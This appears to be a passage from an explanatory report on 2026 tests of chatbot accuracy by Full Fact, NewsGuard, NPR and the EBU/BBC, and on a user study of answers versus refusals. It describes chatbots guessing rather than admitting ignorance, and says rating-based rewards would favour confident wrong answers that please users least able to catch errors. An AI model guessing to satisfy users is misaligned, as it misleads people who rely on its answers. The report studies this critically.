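Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established falsehoods. But some answers were out of date. For example, on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

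One of Gemini's errors shows how a correct calculation can produce a false answer. Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 who had arrived in July. The result, 12,210, was wrong because it still included arrivals on 1 August. Checking both original figures against their sources would not have revealed the mistake.

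Another 2026 test compared chatbots with the AI summaries at the top of search results. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these stories, while the AI summaries did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Some summaries may have repeated false stories from the search results, which would explain part of the difference.

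### Pressure to answer

The chatbots in the EBU and BBC study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the BBC's first round. The report cites a similar change in NewsGuard's tests, where the share of questions that chatbots did not answer fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard thought this had led to more false information, because chatbots now answered questions they would once have declined.

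The BBC's results fit that explanation less well. In the first round, chatbots declined 13 questions, 12 of them put to Gemini, and 46 per cent of Gemini's answers had significant problems with accuracy. In the second round, Gemini declined none, and 25 per cent of its answers had such problems. It had become more accurate while answering more questions, so its trade-off curve had probably shifted. The chatbots had also begun searching the web as they answered, according to NewsGuard, which gave them facts they would otherwise have lacked.

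Users' reactions give developers a reason to let systems keep giving such answers. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants strongly preferred false answers to none. On a five-point scale, true answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, while answers in general scored about 1.9 points higher than declining. If a developer used ratings like these as a reward, even a guess certain to be wrong would score higher than "I don't know". Such a reward would encourage guessing more than the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

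Replies that explained why the chatbot declined still scored poorly. When it declined 2 of 18 questions, satisfaction with those replies rose from 1.23 to 1.91 if it said that it had found too little information or conflicting information. When it declined 4 of 18, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was small enough to be due to chance.

Participants who strongly wanted definite answers preferred the chatbot that never declined to answer, rating it 0.41 points higher overall than the chatbots that did decline. These participants were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones, so a chatbot that always answered to please them would mislead people who are less able to notice its errors.

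Across all participants, however, the chatbots that declined received about the same overall ratings as the one that always answered, even though people disliked the individual refusals to answer. A developer who looks only at ratings of single replies, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, may therefore overestimate how much admitting ignorance lowers people's opinion of the system. The experiment was short, though, and people who use a chatbot every day might lose patience with one that often declines.
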